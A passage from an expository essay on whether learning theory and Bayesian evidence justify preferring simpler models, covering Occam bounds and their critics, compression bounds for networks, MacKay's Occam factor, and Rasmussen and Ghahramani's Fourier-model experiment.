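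The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example in the note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He lists all possible classification rules in a fixed order, shortest first, and numbers them. With n examples, he considers only the rules whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n. The prime 2 gives rule 16, the prime 3 gives rule 7,625,597,484,987, and the prime 5 gives a rule whose number has 2,185 digits. Later primes give far larger numbers, so nearly all of these rules are extremely long.

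But there are few of these rules: with 200 examples there are 46 eligible primes, and so 46 rules. The chance that a given rule with an error above 5 per cent fits all 200 examples is below 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. The chance that any of the 46 has an error that high and still fits them all is therefore below about 0.0016. If one of these rules fits the data, it deserves as much confidence as a rule that fits from any other set of 46, however complicated it is.

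These rules do have short descriptions, such as "rule number m^(m^m) for m = 7", but Shalizi points out that a random set of the same size would work equally well. A code could give each member of the random set a six-bit label, but only if somebody had written out the set in advance. Any small set becomes a set of short hypotheses in a code designed for it, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one code's measure of simplicity over another's.

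Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, supported the objection with a theorem. An Occam algorithm in effect searches the C simplest hypotheses, where the proof limits how large C can be. Herrmann defined an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the C most complex ones and proved that it learns from equally few examples. By the reasoning that people apply to the original theorem, this would justify a preference for complexity. He concluded that the learning guarantee comes from the limit on the number of hypotheses, together with an unstated assumption that even a restricted set contains one close enough to the truth to fit the data.

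### A reply on behalf of Occam algorithms

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, answered that Anti-Occam algorithms are not well defined. A hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions of ever greater length, just as one can pad a computer program with useless lines. Description length has a minimum of zero bits but no maximum, so an Anti-Occam algorithm has no most complex description to start from. Shalizi, who sympathises with much of their paper, finds this unfair to Herrmann. He thinks Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but, like Occam algorithms, depend on the choice of code.

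Their more important point is about the unstated assumption that the set contains a good hypothesis. The guarantee is useless if no hypothesis in the set fits the data, so anyone who picks a small set of complex hypotheses must know beforehand that one of them will. Shalizi's 46 rules would be useless for nearly every real problem. An Occam algorithm doesn't need that knowledge, because its length limit is always at least the length of the true rule. In practice, a learner can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until one fits.

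This advantage is real but limited. Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that any other ranking of hypotheses would work in principle, if it has a lowest rank to start from. Length is convenient because the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with it, which keeps the early sets small. The procedure needs few examples only if the true rule comes early in the ranking. If the rule's shortest description takes 10,000 bits, the formula requires about 139,000 examples at ε = δ = 0.05, not 1,460. The starting point matters less than whether the chosen code happens to give the true rule a short description.

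Board and Pitt proved a partial converse of the theorem in 1990. For many families of rules, if an efficient PAC learner exists, so does an Occam algorithm. Their result covers families in which adding a finite list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the same family. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed a limitation of their proof, in which the length of the output depended on δ. The converse makes Occam algorithms sensible to try when little is known about a problem, but it does not show that they need fewer examples than other learners. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that none of this is evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be accurate.

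### No-free-lunch theorems

Domingos also drew on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s. Murphy and Pazzani's decision trees illustrate these theorems. The trees are built from only 20 of the 32 possible examples, and the other 12 could have any of 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of labels. Each unseen example is positive in half of these combinations. If all the combinations are equally likely, any set of predictions therefore gets 6 of the 12 right on average, whether it comes from the smallest tree that fits the 20 examples, the largest, or coin tosses.

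For every problem on which the smaller of two trees predicts the 12 unseen labels more accurately, reversing those labels gives a problem on which it is less accurate by the same margin. This rules out the second razor as a universal principle, as Domingos said, and also a universal preference for complexity.

The theorems do not show that a preference for simplicity fails on the problems people actually have, because they give all rules equal weight and most rules have no pattern. The 32 examples allow 2^32 rules, about 4.3 billion, and fewer than one in a thousand of these can have a description of 21 bits or less, whatever code is used. Murphy and Pazzani's own rule can be stated in one line, and for that rule the smaller of two trees was usually the better choice. Keinath-Esmail and Louis hold that much real data is also highly structured, and that the open question is why the data people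 care about is so simple.

The theorems also do not contradict the Occam bound, which applies only if the learner finds a short hypothesis that fits. If the labels of 1,460 examples were coin tosses, the chance that any hypothesis of at most 100 bits fitted them all would be below 2^101/2^1,460, so the learner would almost certainly find none.

### Simplicity as a property of the model class

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg accepts these objections but still defends a version of the razor in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024). He argues that the relevant simplicity belongs to the model class, not to any single model. He starts with a learner that picks a function with the lowest training error from a given class. If the class has finite VC dimension, then for any source of data, enough examples will bring this learner within ε of the best function in the class with probability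 at least 1 − δ. Such a guarantee is possible only for classes of finite VC dimension, a link that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues spelled out in 1989. The number of examples needed rises in proportion to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This guarantee is relative to the class, so it ensures only that the learned function is close to the best one in the class, which may still be poor. No-free-lunch theorems rule out only guarantees that aren't relative to a class. Sterkenburg thinks the relative guarantee is worth having because nobody approaches a problem without any beliefs about it. Designers express their beliefs through their choice of class, and since simpler classes come with better guarantees, they should choose the simplest class that does justice to those beliefs. Their beliefs also limit how simple the class can be. A class with a single function, for example, has a VC dimension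 of 0, but choosing it means deciding on the answer before learning anything.

For the digit networks, this means that a designer with good reason to think 100 hidden units are enough should prefer the small network's class. The argument is of little help to a designer who has no idea whether 100 units are enough.

When prior knowledge is this weak, a designer can consider several classes at once. Vladimir Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation ranks the classes, adds a penalty that rises with VC dimension to each one's training error, and selects the class with the lowest total. For example, three networks of increasing size might have training errors of 8, 4 and 3 per cent and penalties of 2, 4 and 7 percentage points. The totals are 10, 8 and 10, so the method selects the middle network. The ranking is still an assumption, but a much weaker one than committing to a single class.

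Sterkenburg's argument gives the razor a defensible meaning, but its guarantees are too weak for practical use with networks. Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote an explicit bound from 1989 for the favourable case where some function in the class makes no errors. For a single unit that separates 784-pixel images into two classes, with a VC dimension of 785, the bound requires about a million examples at ε = 0.05, or 17 times the size of MNIST. Such bounds must hold even for the worst possible source of data, and experiments in the early 1990s showed that learners can succeed with far fewer examples. Sterkenburg concedes that the theory seems unable to explain how deep networks generalise.

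### Bounds for trained networks

Counting every function a network could express is what makes these numbers so large. The countable-hypothesis bound instead takes account of which function the training actually produced. Before seeing the data, the designer gives every hypothesis h a weight P(h), its prior, such that all the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

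holds for all hypotheses at once, where n is the number of training examples. The proof resembles the earlier one, except that each hypothesis now gets its own share, δ × P(h), of the acceptable probability of failure. For a single hypothesis, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ × P(h) and solving for t gives the square root, and the shares add up to no more than δ.

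This bound is weaker because the hypothesis no longer has to fit every example. For 100 bits and 1,460 examples, the square root is about 0.17, whereas the earlier theorem gave 0.05. As Wilson points out, the prior need not contain the true hypothesis or be used in training, and a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

Wilson's choice of prior gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If a trained network's compressed file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second term accounts for marking where the file ends. To compute a bound, one trains the network by any method, then measures its training error and compressed file size. The bound is the training error plus a square-root term, which the table gives for 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence.

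| Trained network | File size in bits | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 1 kB | 8,192 | 0.24 |
| Compressed to 10 kB | 81,920 | 0.75 |
| 1 million parameters at 4 bits | 4,000,000 | 5.3 |
| 1 million parameters at 32 bits | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantees in the last two rows are meaningless. The 10 kB network's guarantee is nearly meaningless too, because even with no training errors it only limits the error rate to 75 per cent, and random guessing among ten classes gets 90 per cent wrong. To get an allowance of 0.10 with MNIST's 60,000 images, the network would have to fit in a file of about 1,700 bits, or 0.2 kB.

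Nevertheless, under this bound a network with many parameters counts as simpler than one with few, and gets a better guarantee, if its file compresses to a smaller size. The designer must choose the compression method in advance or add the information needed to identify it to the compressed size. Choosing the best of 16 methods adds four bits. The objection about small sets still applies, because a designer could assign the large weights to a few complicated functions and get an equally valid bound for them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argued in 2026 that a gap remains here for individual models.

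Researchers have made such bounds informative by compressing networks much harder. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), in 2019 Zhou and colleagues measured a network's complexity by the code length of its compressed form. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks further by training them within a small subspace of the parameter space, which left only a few coordinates to store, and then rounding those coordinates coarsely. Their bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In 2024 they adapted the approach to language models, whose loss is a real number rather than simply right or wrong.

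More recent work has focused on language models, which train on so many tokens (words or pieces of words) that even a large model file can be small compared with the data. The best earlier bounds for models with an efficient balance of size and training data came from rounding each parameter to 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) improves on them with a compression method that uses training data generated by the model itself. For a fixed amount of data, its bounds get tighter as the model grows, tracking the true test loss. When data and model grow together in the efficient proportion, the compressed size per parameter falls and the predicted generalisation gap shrinks towards zero. Under these bounds, models with more parameters have stronger guarantees, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters.

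*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) acknowledges that even the best bounds remain much weaker than an ordinary test. The formula shows why. If a designer sets aside 10,000 images and uses them once, on one finished network, there is only one hypothesis to consider, so its prior can be 1. The allowance is then 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, whether the network has 79,510 parameters or a billion. Compression bounds can help explain why a trained network generalises, but a designer choosing between the two digit networks will learn far more from held-back images.

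That advantage shrinks when the designer tests many networks on the same images and keeps the best, the kind of search Domingos blamed for overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies a description-length bound to this problem when AI agents do the machine-learning research. In one arrangement, a second program must reproduce the agent's final model from a short written prompt, so the held-back data can influence the model only through the prompt. If the prompt carries at most 100 bits, there are at most 2^100 possible models, and with 10,000 held-back images their measured error is within about 6 percentage points of their true error at 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the size of the model.

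## How does Bayesian inference penalise complexity on its own?

The countable-hypothesis bound lets the designer give complicated hypotheses the largest weights. Bayesian inference also starts from weights fixed before the data are seen, but it uses them to compare whole model classes. A flexible class can lose that comparison even if nobody set out to favour simplicity. The physicist David MacKay brought this argument to neural-network researchers in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). He credited the framework to Gull and Skilling, and its foundations to work the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published in 1939.

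MacKay defines a model as a model class with two sets of probabilities. The prior, P(w | H), is the plausibility of each parameter setting w under model H before the data arrive. The likelihood, P(D | w, H), is the probability the model gives to the data D when its parameters are w. For the small digit network, D consists of the 60,000 training labels. Once a formula has converted the network's ten outputs into probabilities, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities given to the correct labels.

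Bayes' rule says that the plausibility of a parameter setting after the data, the posterior, is likelihood times prior, divided by a constant. People who only want to fit one model usually ignore this constant. MacKay called it the evidence:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw.

A model's evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior. When Bayes' rule is applied to models rather than parameters, a model's posterior probability is proportional to its evidence times its prior probability. If two models have equal prior probabilities, the one with the higher evidence is therefore more probable given the data.

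For any fixed setting w, the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1. The evidence is an average of such probabilities, so it also adds up to 1 over all data sets. A model that can produce many different data sets has to divide this total among them, which leaves little for each. MacKay drew this as two curves over a line of all possible data sets, a tall narrow one for the simple model and a low wide one for the powerful model, with the same area under both. Where the narrow curve is higher, the simple model has more evidence, even though the powerful model can also account for the data.

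### Two models of a coin

Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence. One model has no parameters and fixes the probability of heads at 1/2. The other has one parameter, the probability of heads, with a uniform prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, and the fair coin gives each of them probability 1/1,024. Under the other model, if the probability of heads is p, a sequence with k heads has probability p^k (1 − p)^(10−k). Averaging over all values of p gives k!(10 − k)!/11!, which equals 1/(11N), where N is the number of sequences with k heads. For five heads, N is 252, so the evidence is 1/2,772. For nine heads, N is 10, so the evidence is 1/110.

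| Heads in ten tosses | Evidence, fair coin | Evidence, unknown bias | Model with more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | Fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,310 | Fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | Fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | Unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

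The flexible model can match the fair coin exactly by setting p to 0.5, so its best fit is never worse. But after five heads in ten tosses its evidence is lower, because the evidence is an average over values of p, including values such as 0.9, under which the observed sequence is about 165 times less probable than under a fair coin. The gap widens with more tosses if half are still heads, and at 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the evidence for the fair coin is about 25 times higher.

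The evidence can be misleadingly high for a model invented after seeing the data. After the ten tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence. The evidence for that hypothesis is 1, higher than any value in the table. MacKay discusses this case, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. He answers that it belongs to a huge class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a tiny prior probability. The coin example has 1,024 of them, one for each possible sequence. If together they get as much prior probability as the fair coin, each gets 1/1,024 of that amount, which cancels its advantage over the fair coin. As with a code for describing networks, the comparison is only fair if the models were fixed before the data were seen.

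One could also build a preference for simplicity into the models' prior probabilities. Patrick and Wallace did so in 1982, when they compared theories about the geometry of ancient stone circles and based the prior probabilities on the lengths of computer programs. MacKay regarded this as a separate razor and left it out, so all the penalties in his paper come from the evidence.

### The Occam factor

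Suppose a model has one parameter, and its prior spreads evenly over a range of 10, so that its height is 1/10 throughout. After the data arrive, only values within a range of about 0.1 remain plausible. Outside that range the likelihood is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the integral. Inside it, the likelihood is close to its best value, L. The evidence is therefore about L × 1/10 × 0.1, or L/100. In general,

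evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width ÷ prior width).

The ratio of the posterior width to the prior width is the Occam factor, here 1/100. A rival model that fixes the parameter in advance has no such penalty, so the model with the free parameter has higher evidence only if its best fit makes the data more than 100 times as probable as the rival does. With 100 training examples, raising the probability of each by about 4.7 per cent is enough, since 1.047^100 is about 100.

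In the coin example, nine heads fit best with p = 0.9, which makes the sequence about 40 times as probable as a fair coin does. The Occam factor is about 0.23, because ten tosses narrow the plausible values of p to roughly a quarter of the original range. Multiplying the two gives the 9.3 in the table. With five heads in ten tosses, the best fit is no better than the fair coin, so the Occam factor of 0.37 only lowers the evidence for the model with adjustable p.

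MacKay also interpreted the factor by counting submodels. A prior range of 10 contains 100 intervals of length 0.1, and each can be treated as a separate submodel, only one of which remains plausible given the data. The size of the factor's logarithm measures how much information we gain about the parameter from the data, about 6.6 bits for a factor of 1/100.

When the data determine several parameters independently, their factors multiply, so three parameters like this one would reduce the evidence by a factor of a million. But a parameter whose plausible range is as wide after the data as before has a factor of 1, so it adds no penalty. The penalty therefore falls on parameters that need fine tuning, and it cannot be calculated from a parameter count. MacKay pointed out that, unlike the VC dimension, this measure of complexity depends on the data set. He also stressed that it is unrelated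 to how much computation a model needs, which he considered a matter for decision theory. The evidence therefore does not support the first razor, which for networks rests mainly on the need to limit computation.

### MacKay's drawing, computed

MacKay sketched his two curves, but *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) calculated such curves for a problem small enough to list every possible data set. Nine points form a 3 by 3 grid, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. Each point has one of two labels, which gives 2^9 = 512 data sets. Murray and Ghahramani compared four models. Model 0 has no parameters and gives every labelling probability 1/512. Model 1 is a single unit with one weight, and it uses only a point's horizontal position. Model 2 adds a weight for the vertical position, and model 3 adds a bias. Each parameter had a bell-shaped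 prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. They approximated the integrals by averaging the likelihoods over 100 million parameter settings drawn from the prior.

The results agreed with MacKay's main point. Model 3, which can imitate the other three, spread its probability over more data sets than models 1 and 2, and on some data sets it had less evidence than a more limited model. In one of these, the left and middle columns have one label and the right column has the other. Model 3 can place its boundary exactly between the middle and right columns, so some of its settings fit this labelling better than any setting of model 2. Model 2 still had more evidence because the labelling is more typical of what it produces. Model 1 had the most evidence, even though it gives the middle column even odds whatever its weight, because it puts most of its probability on 16 labellings,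 including this one, at roughly 0.05 each.

The calculation also contradicted two things that a reader might take from the sketch. Model 0, which has no parameters, had the widest curve, though a reader might expect it to have the narrowest, and it had the most evidence for a large range of data sets that follow no straight boundary. Murray and Ghahramani noted that another model without parameters could just as well give probability 1/8 to each of eight chosen labellings, and concluded that "parameter counting has no real meaning". The two labellings that model 3 made most probable were also among the least probable under models 1 and 2, whose boundaries have to pass through the centre of the grid, whereas the sketch suggests that data sets run in one order from simple to complex.

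### How much depends on the prior

The Occam factor has the width of the prior in its denominator, and this width is often hard to justify. If the prior range in the example above were 1,000 instead of 10, the data would still narrow the parameter to about 0.1 and the fitted model would make practically the same predictions, but its evidence would be 100 times lower.

The penalty in the coin example also depends on the prior, even when the number of parameters stays at one. Suppose the second model allows only probabilities of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally plausible. After five heads in ten tosses, the fair coin is ahead by only 1.07 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. After nine heads, the flexible model is ahead by 1.4 to 1 instead of 9.3 to 1. MacKay did not see this as a problem, because he counted the same formula with a different prior as a different model, and he recommended trying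 many priors and comparing their evidence.

Critics such as Domingos have long objected to the evidence's sensitivity to the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with data scattered around an unknown average. Once the prior for the average is reasonably wide, widening it further hardly changes the predictions but sharply lowers the evidence. The paper also constructs a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place, which fits the data poorly but has more evidence than a well-fitting model with a wide prior. According to *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), the evidence penalises only the notion of complexity that the prior defines, which may not suit the task.

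Choosing the prior by its evidence, as MacKay advised, can also lead to overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to define the centre of a prior over curves, and trained it to maximise the evidence on 50 data points. The resulting model fit those points closely but made wrong and very confident predictions beyond them. A sufficiently flexible search over priors can come close to the Sure Thing hypothesis, and the Occam factor does not prevent this.

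### The evidence of a neural network

Murray and Ghahramani could draw parameter settings at random because their largest model had only three parameters. For a network with 79,510 parameters, almost every random draw classifies the images at chance level, and random sampling would never find the rare settings that contribute nearly all of the integral. Researchers therefore approximate the evidence, and the approximation can reverse the result.

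MacKay's method, the Laplace approximation, finds one well-fitting parameter setting and treats the posterior as a bell-shaped hill around it. The curvature at the top gives the hill's width, which is used to calculate the Occam factor. For the small digit network, describing the curvature takes a table of 79,510 × 79,510 numbers, about 6.3 billion, and the table for the large network has a hundred times as many entries. In practice, researchers keep only parts of the table.

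A network's posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units and their weights leaves the function unchanged, so a network with 100 hidden units has at least 100! equivalent settings, a number with 158 digits. MacKay recommended multiplying the Laplace estimate of the evidence by the number of such duplicates, but this does not account for peaks that correspond to different functions. Lotfi and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the model predicts sin(w). Widening the prior takes in more equally good values of w, so the true evidence stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate counts only one of them and keeps falling.

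The Bayesian information criterion, a still cruder formula, uses only the best fit and the parameter count. It estimates the log evidence as the log-likelihood of the best fit minus half the number of parameters times ln n, where n is the number of examples. For the small digit network on MNIST, half the parameter count is 39,755 and ln n is 11.0, so the penalty is about 437,000. Guessing every digit with probability 1/10 has no penalty and a log-likelihood of about −138,000, so the formula would rank it above a network that classified every training image correctly and with certainty. The formula assumes far more examples than parameters, so it isn't suited to such a network, but the example shows that a parameter count can be a very poor substitute for the Occam factor.

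Another common method, variational inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and computes a lower limit on the evidence, the ELBO. In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) proved for linear regression that if the simpler distribution treats the parameters' uncertainties as independent, maximising the ELBO attributes too much of the data to noise, and the model underfits. If the distribution allows uncertainty in only a limited number of directions, the model overfits. They confirmed both effects on sets of 20 data points with 1,024 features. As far as they know, nobody uses the overfitting version in practice, but the independent version is popular for deep networks.

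### Evidence and accuracy on new data

Even an exact value of the evidence would not tell a designer which trained network will do best on new images. MacKay's companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), reported a good correlation between evidence and generalisation for models well matched to the problem. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the two measure different things. The evidence is the probability that the model would have produced the training data before it had learned anything, while the designer wants to know how well it predicts after learning.

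The difference is visible when the evidence is written as a product of the probabilities the model gives each example, based on those before it. With the uniform prior on the coin, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For nine heads followed by a tail, the model gives the heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10, and the tail 1/11. Their product is 1/110, as in the table. The early predictions, made when the model knew almost nothing, count as much as the late ones. A model with a vague prior may therefore have less evidence than its rivals because it predicted the first examples badly, even if it learned fast and predicted better than they did from then on.

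Lotfi and colleagues observed this in exact calculations on curves built from sine waves, where the evidence favoured the worse predictor for training sets of 50 to 296 points. With enough data, the early terms stop mattering and the evidence is highest for the true model, if it is among the candidates. They found no sign that neural networks trained on ordinary image collections have close to that much data.

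They trained 25 neural networks of different widths and depths to classify images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and compared the ranking by evidence with the ranking by test accuracy. With a narrow prior, the rankings agreed fairly well. As they widened the prior, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. When they chose the prior's width by maximising the evidence, the correlation over all 25 networks became positive again. With a single prior width for all layers, however, it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks, one of the two families they tested.

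These were Laplace estimates, which penalise large parameter counts heavily, so the experiment cannot distinguish faults in the evidence from faults in the approximation. The sine-wave result does not have this weakness, so it supports their argument better.

One proposed partial remedy is to drop the early factors of the evidence. This means fitting the model to part of the training data, usually 80 per cent, and computing the evidence only for the remaining examples. This conditional version correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, although the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident, fitted the trend less well.

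The conditional evidence is also close to an ordinary test on held-back data, as Andreas Kirsch argued in a reply, ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*. Kirsch found that the code behind one figure in the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' paper had computed the ordinary validation loss (the loss on held-back examples) instead of the conditional evidence. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and replied that it affected a single panel, that the new result was qualitatively the same, and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. Comparing the two versions of the figure, Kirsch concluded that the validation loss, if averaged over the posterior, had tracked test accuracy better than the corrected measure did. In a small regression experiment, Kirsch also found that the full evidence failed to identify the best of three models, and that the conditional evidence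 identified it only after four fifths of the data. Kirsch advised that no single criterion suits every purpose.

Some researchers still defend the evidence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points to theorems from the same family as the compression bounds. Under these theorems, high evidence guarantees good average performance on new data if the Bayesian inference is also done correctly. The paper describes the debate as "far from concluded". Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested a bound of this kind. It depends mainly on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which is the evidence for functions rather than parameters. For one standard image network, ResNet-50, the bound ranked MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images in the correct order of difficulty, and it rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. Many popular measures based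 on the trained weights failed such tests.

However, Zhang and Louis compared data sets for a fixed network, whereas a designer must choose between networks for one data set. Their method also approximates the network with a simpler statistical model that cannot learn new features from the data, so it misses part of the effect of training.

Recent work on language models suggests that the evidence can be a poor guide even for choosing a prior. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) adapted a pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, to new tasks by training small additions to its weights. They set a prior on the size of these additions before training, based on how far the labels departed from the pretrained model's predictions. The adapted model gave better probabilities for new examples with this prior than with one chosen by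 maximising the evidence.

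## Why did Rasmussen and Ghahramani find that very large models can do well?

Under some priors, the evidence does not favour small models at all. Carl Edward Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani showed this in *Occam's Razor*, a short paper for the NIPS conference of 2000 that shares its title with the 1987 paper on learning theory. They had noticed that Bayesian researchers disagreed about how many hidden units a neural network should have.

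Some researchers compute the evidence for networks of several sizes and choose the size with the highest value. They expect the evidence to form an Occam's hill, with its peak at a middle size. Others use as many hidden units as their computers can handle and don't compare sizes. They argue that almost nobody believes a handful of units generated the real data, so a prior that excludes larger networks does not reflect the designer's beliefs. Both groups average their predictions over the weights instead of relying on a single setting.

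If the evidence always rises and then falls as a model grows, a designer who uses 1,000 hidden units where 100 would do ends up with lower evidence. If the advocates of large models are right, the extra 900 units do no statistical harm and only add computing time.

### Neal's very wide networks

Advocates of large models could cite Radford Neal's *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1994). Neal observed that a prior on a network's weights has no direct meaning. It matters through the prior over functions that it implies, which is the distribution of functions one gets by drawing the weights at random. Neal showed how to choose priors on the weights so that the prior over functions approaches a sensible limit as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. With such a prior, there is no need to keep the network small to avoid overfitting.

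The method depends on the scale of the outgoing weights. Each output is a sum of one term per hidden unit, so its prior variance is the number of units times the variance of one term. If every outgoing weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, going from 100 units to 1,000 makes the output variance ten times larger, and functions drawn from the prior become more extreme. If the standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the number of units, it is 0.1 in the small digit network and 0.032 in the large one, and the output variance stays the same. The two networks then have similar priors over functions, although one has ten times as many parameters.

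A sum of many small independent terms has a bell-shaped distribution, and the same holds jointly for the output's values at any set of inputs. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its predictions depend only on the kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. Neal (2022) points out in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that anyone who can compute the kernel can make the predictions with matrix operations instead of a network.

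The type of hidden unit determines how smooth the functions are. With smooth units, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs a small distance Δ apart is about 1 − Δ², with Δ suitably scaled. With step units, it is about 1 − Δ, which gives jagged curves like Brownian motion paths. At Δ = 0.01 the correlations are 0.9999 and 0.99, so the expected squared difference between the two outputs is 100 times larger for the jagged curves.

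Neal tested these priors on synthetic and real data in a doctoral thesis that became the 1996 book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. Large networks gave good results on small data sets, and Neal concluded that a Bayesian need not limit a network's complexity to suit the amount of data. Neal obtained these results by averaging the predictions of many parameter settings drawn from the posterior. In the 2022 talk, Neal still warned that searching for the single best-fitting setting would make such a network overfit drastically, although networks trained in the ordinary way often do not overfit this way.

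### One data set and two priors

Rasmussen and Ghahramani wanted to show both kinds of behaviour in one model. They chose a Fourier model, which builds a curve by adding up waves:

y(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)],

where the sum runs over the frequencies d = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to D. The order D sets the size of the model, which has 2D + 1 parameters: the constant a₀ and two coefficients for each frequency. A model of order 6 has 13 parameters and one of order 500 has 1,001.

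The data were 24 noisy points from a step function that jumps from −1 to 1. The noise had a variance of 0.25, so a typical reading was off by about 0.5. The inputs lay in two groups of 16 and 8 points with a gap between them, and the jump was in the middle of the larger group. No finite sum of waves reproduces a step exactly, and Rasmussen and Ghahramani considered this kind of mismatch typical of real modelling.

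Rasmussen and Ghahramani gave every coefficient a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The precision of a prior is 1 divided by its variance, so a high precision keeps a coefficient close to zero. They made the precision for frequency d proportional to d^γ, where the designer chooses the scaling exponent γ. With γ = 0, all frequencies have the same prior variance. With γ = 3, the prior variance at frequency 2 is an eighth of that at frequency 1, and at frequency 10 it is a thousandth.

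Because the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed waves, Rasmussen and Ghahramani could average exactly over the coefficients and the noise level. They set the overall scale of the coefficients to the value that maximised the evidence, and acknowledged that averaging over the scale would have been better but was difficult. They then compared the 12 orders from 0 to 11.

With γ = 0, the evidence formed an Occam's hill that peaked near D = 6. Rasmussen and Ghahramani attributed the fall beyond the peak to the Occam factor, since a larger model has more coefficients to tune. The model with the highest evidence still did poorly in the gap between the two groups of points, where it predicted a dip with high confidence although no data there supported one.

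With γ = 3, the evidence no longer peaked but levelled off once the order was large enough, and the predictions and their error bars hardly changed as D increased further. Rasmussen and Ghahramani found the error bars of these larger models more reasonable than those of the order-6 model with γ = 0. They judged this from the plots and did not measure error on new points.

### Why the extra waves stop mattering

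The difference arises before the model is fitted to any data. At D = 500 with γ = 0, each of the 500 frequencies has the same share of the prior variance, leaving out the constant term. The 494 frequencies above 6 therefore account for 98.8 per cent of the variance, and a random function drawn from the prior looks like noise. With γ = 3, the shares are proportional to 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on. The first six add up to 1.190 and all 500 to 1.202, so the frequencies above 6 account for only about 1 per cent.

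This affects the prior correlation between the curve's values at neighbouring points. For two inputs a distance Δ apart, the correlation is the average of cos(dΔ) over all frequencies d, weighted by their shares of the variance. The table gives it for Δ = 0.1.

| Scaling exponent | Variance above frequency 6, D = 500 | Correlation at distance 0.1, D = 6 | Correlation at distance 0.1, D = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
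| γ = 0 | 99% | 0.93 | about 0 |
| γ = 3 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With γ = 0, the curve's value at one point in the order-500 model is no guide to its value 0.1 further along. The model therefore gives little probability to data in which neighbouring points mostly agree, as they do on either side of a step. With γ = 3, models of order 6 and order 500 have almost the same prior distribution over curves, so they give almost the same probability to any data set and make almost the same predictions.

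The Occam factor gives the same result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 24 points constrain each coefficient separately and equally. The square of a sine averages ½, so the points add a precision of about 24 × ½ ÷ 0.25 = 48 to each coefficient. If a coefficient at frequency 1 has a prior precision of 1, its precision rises to 49, and its plausible range shrinks to a seventh of its prior width. At frequency 20, with γ = 3, the precision rises only from 8,000 to 8,048, which narrows the range by 0.3 per cent. That coefficient has an Occam factor of almost 1, so it adds almost no penalty.

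### Roughness as the measure of complexity

The experiment did not show which exponent γ a designer should choose. To make γ easier to interpret, Rasmussen and Ghahramani worked out what functions each value produces in very large models. They examined how quickly G(Δ) shrinks as Δ approaches zero, where G(Δ) is the expected squared difference between a random function's values at two inputs a distance Δ apart.

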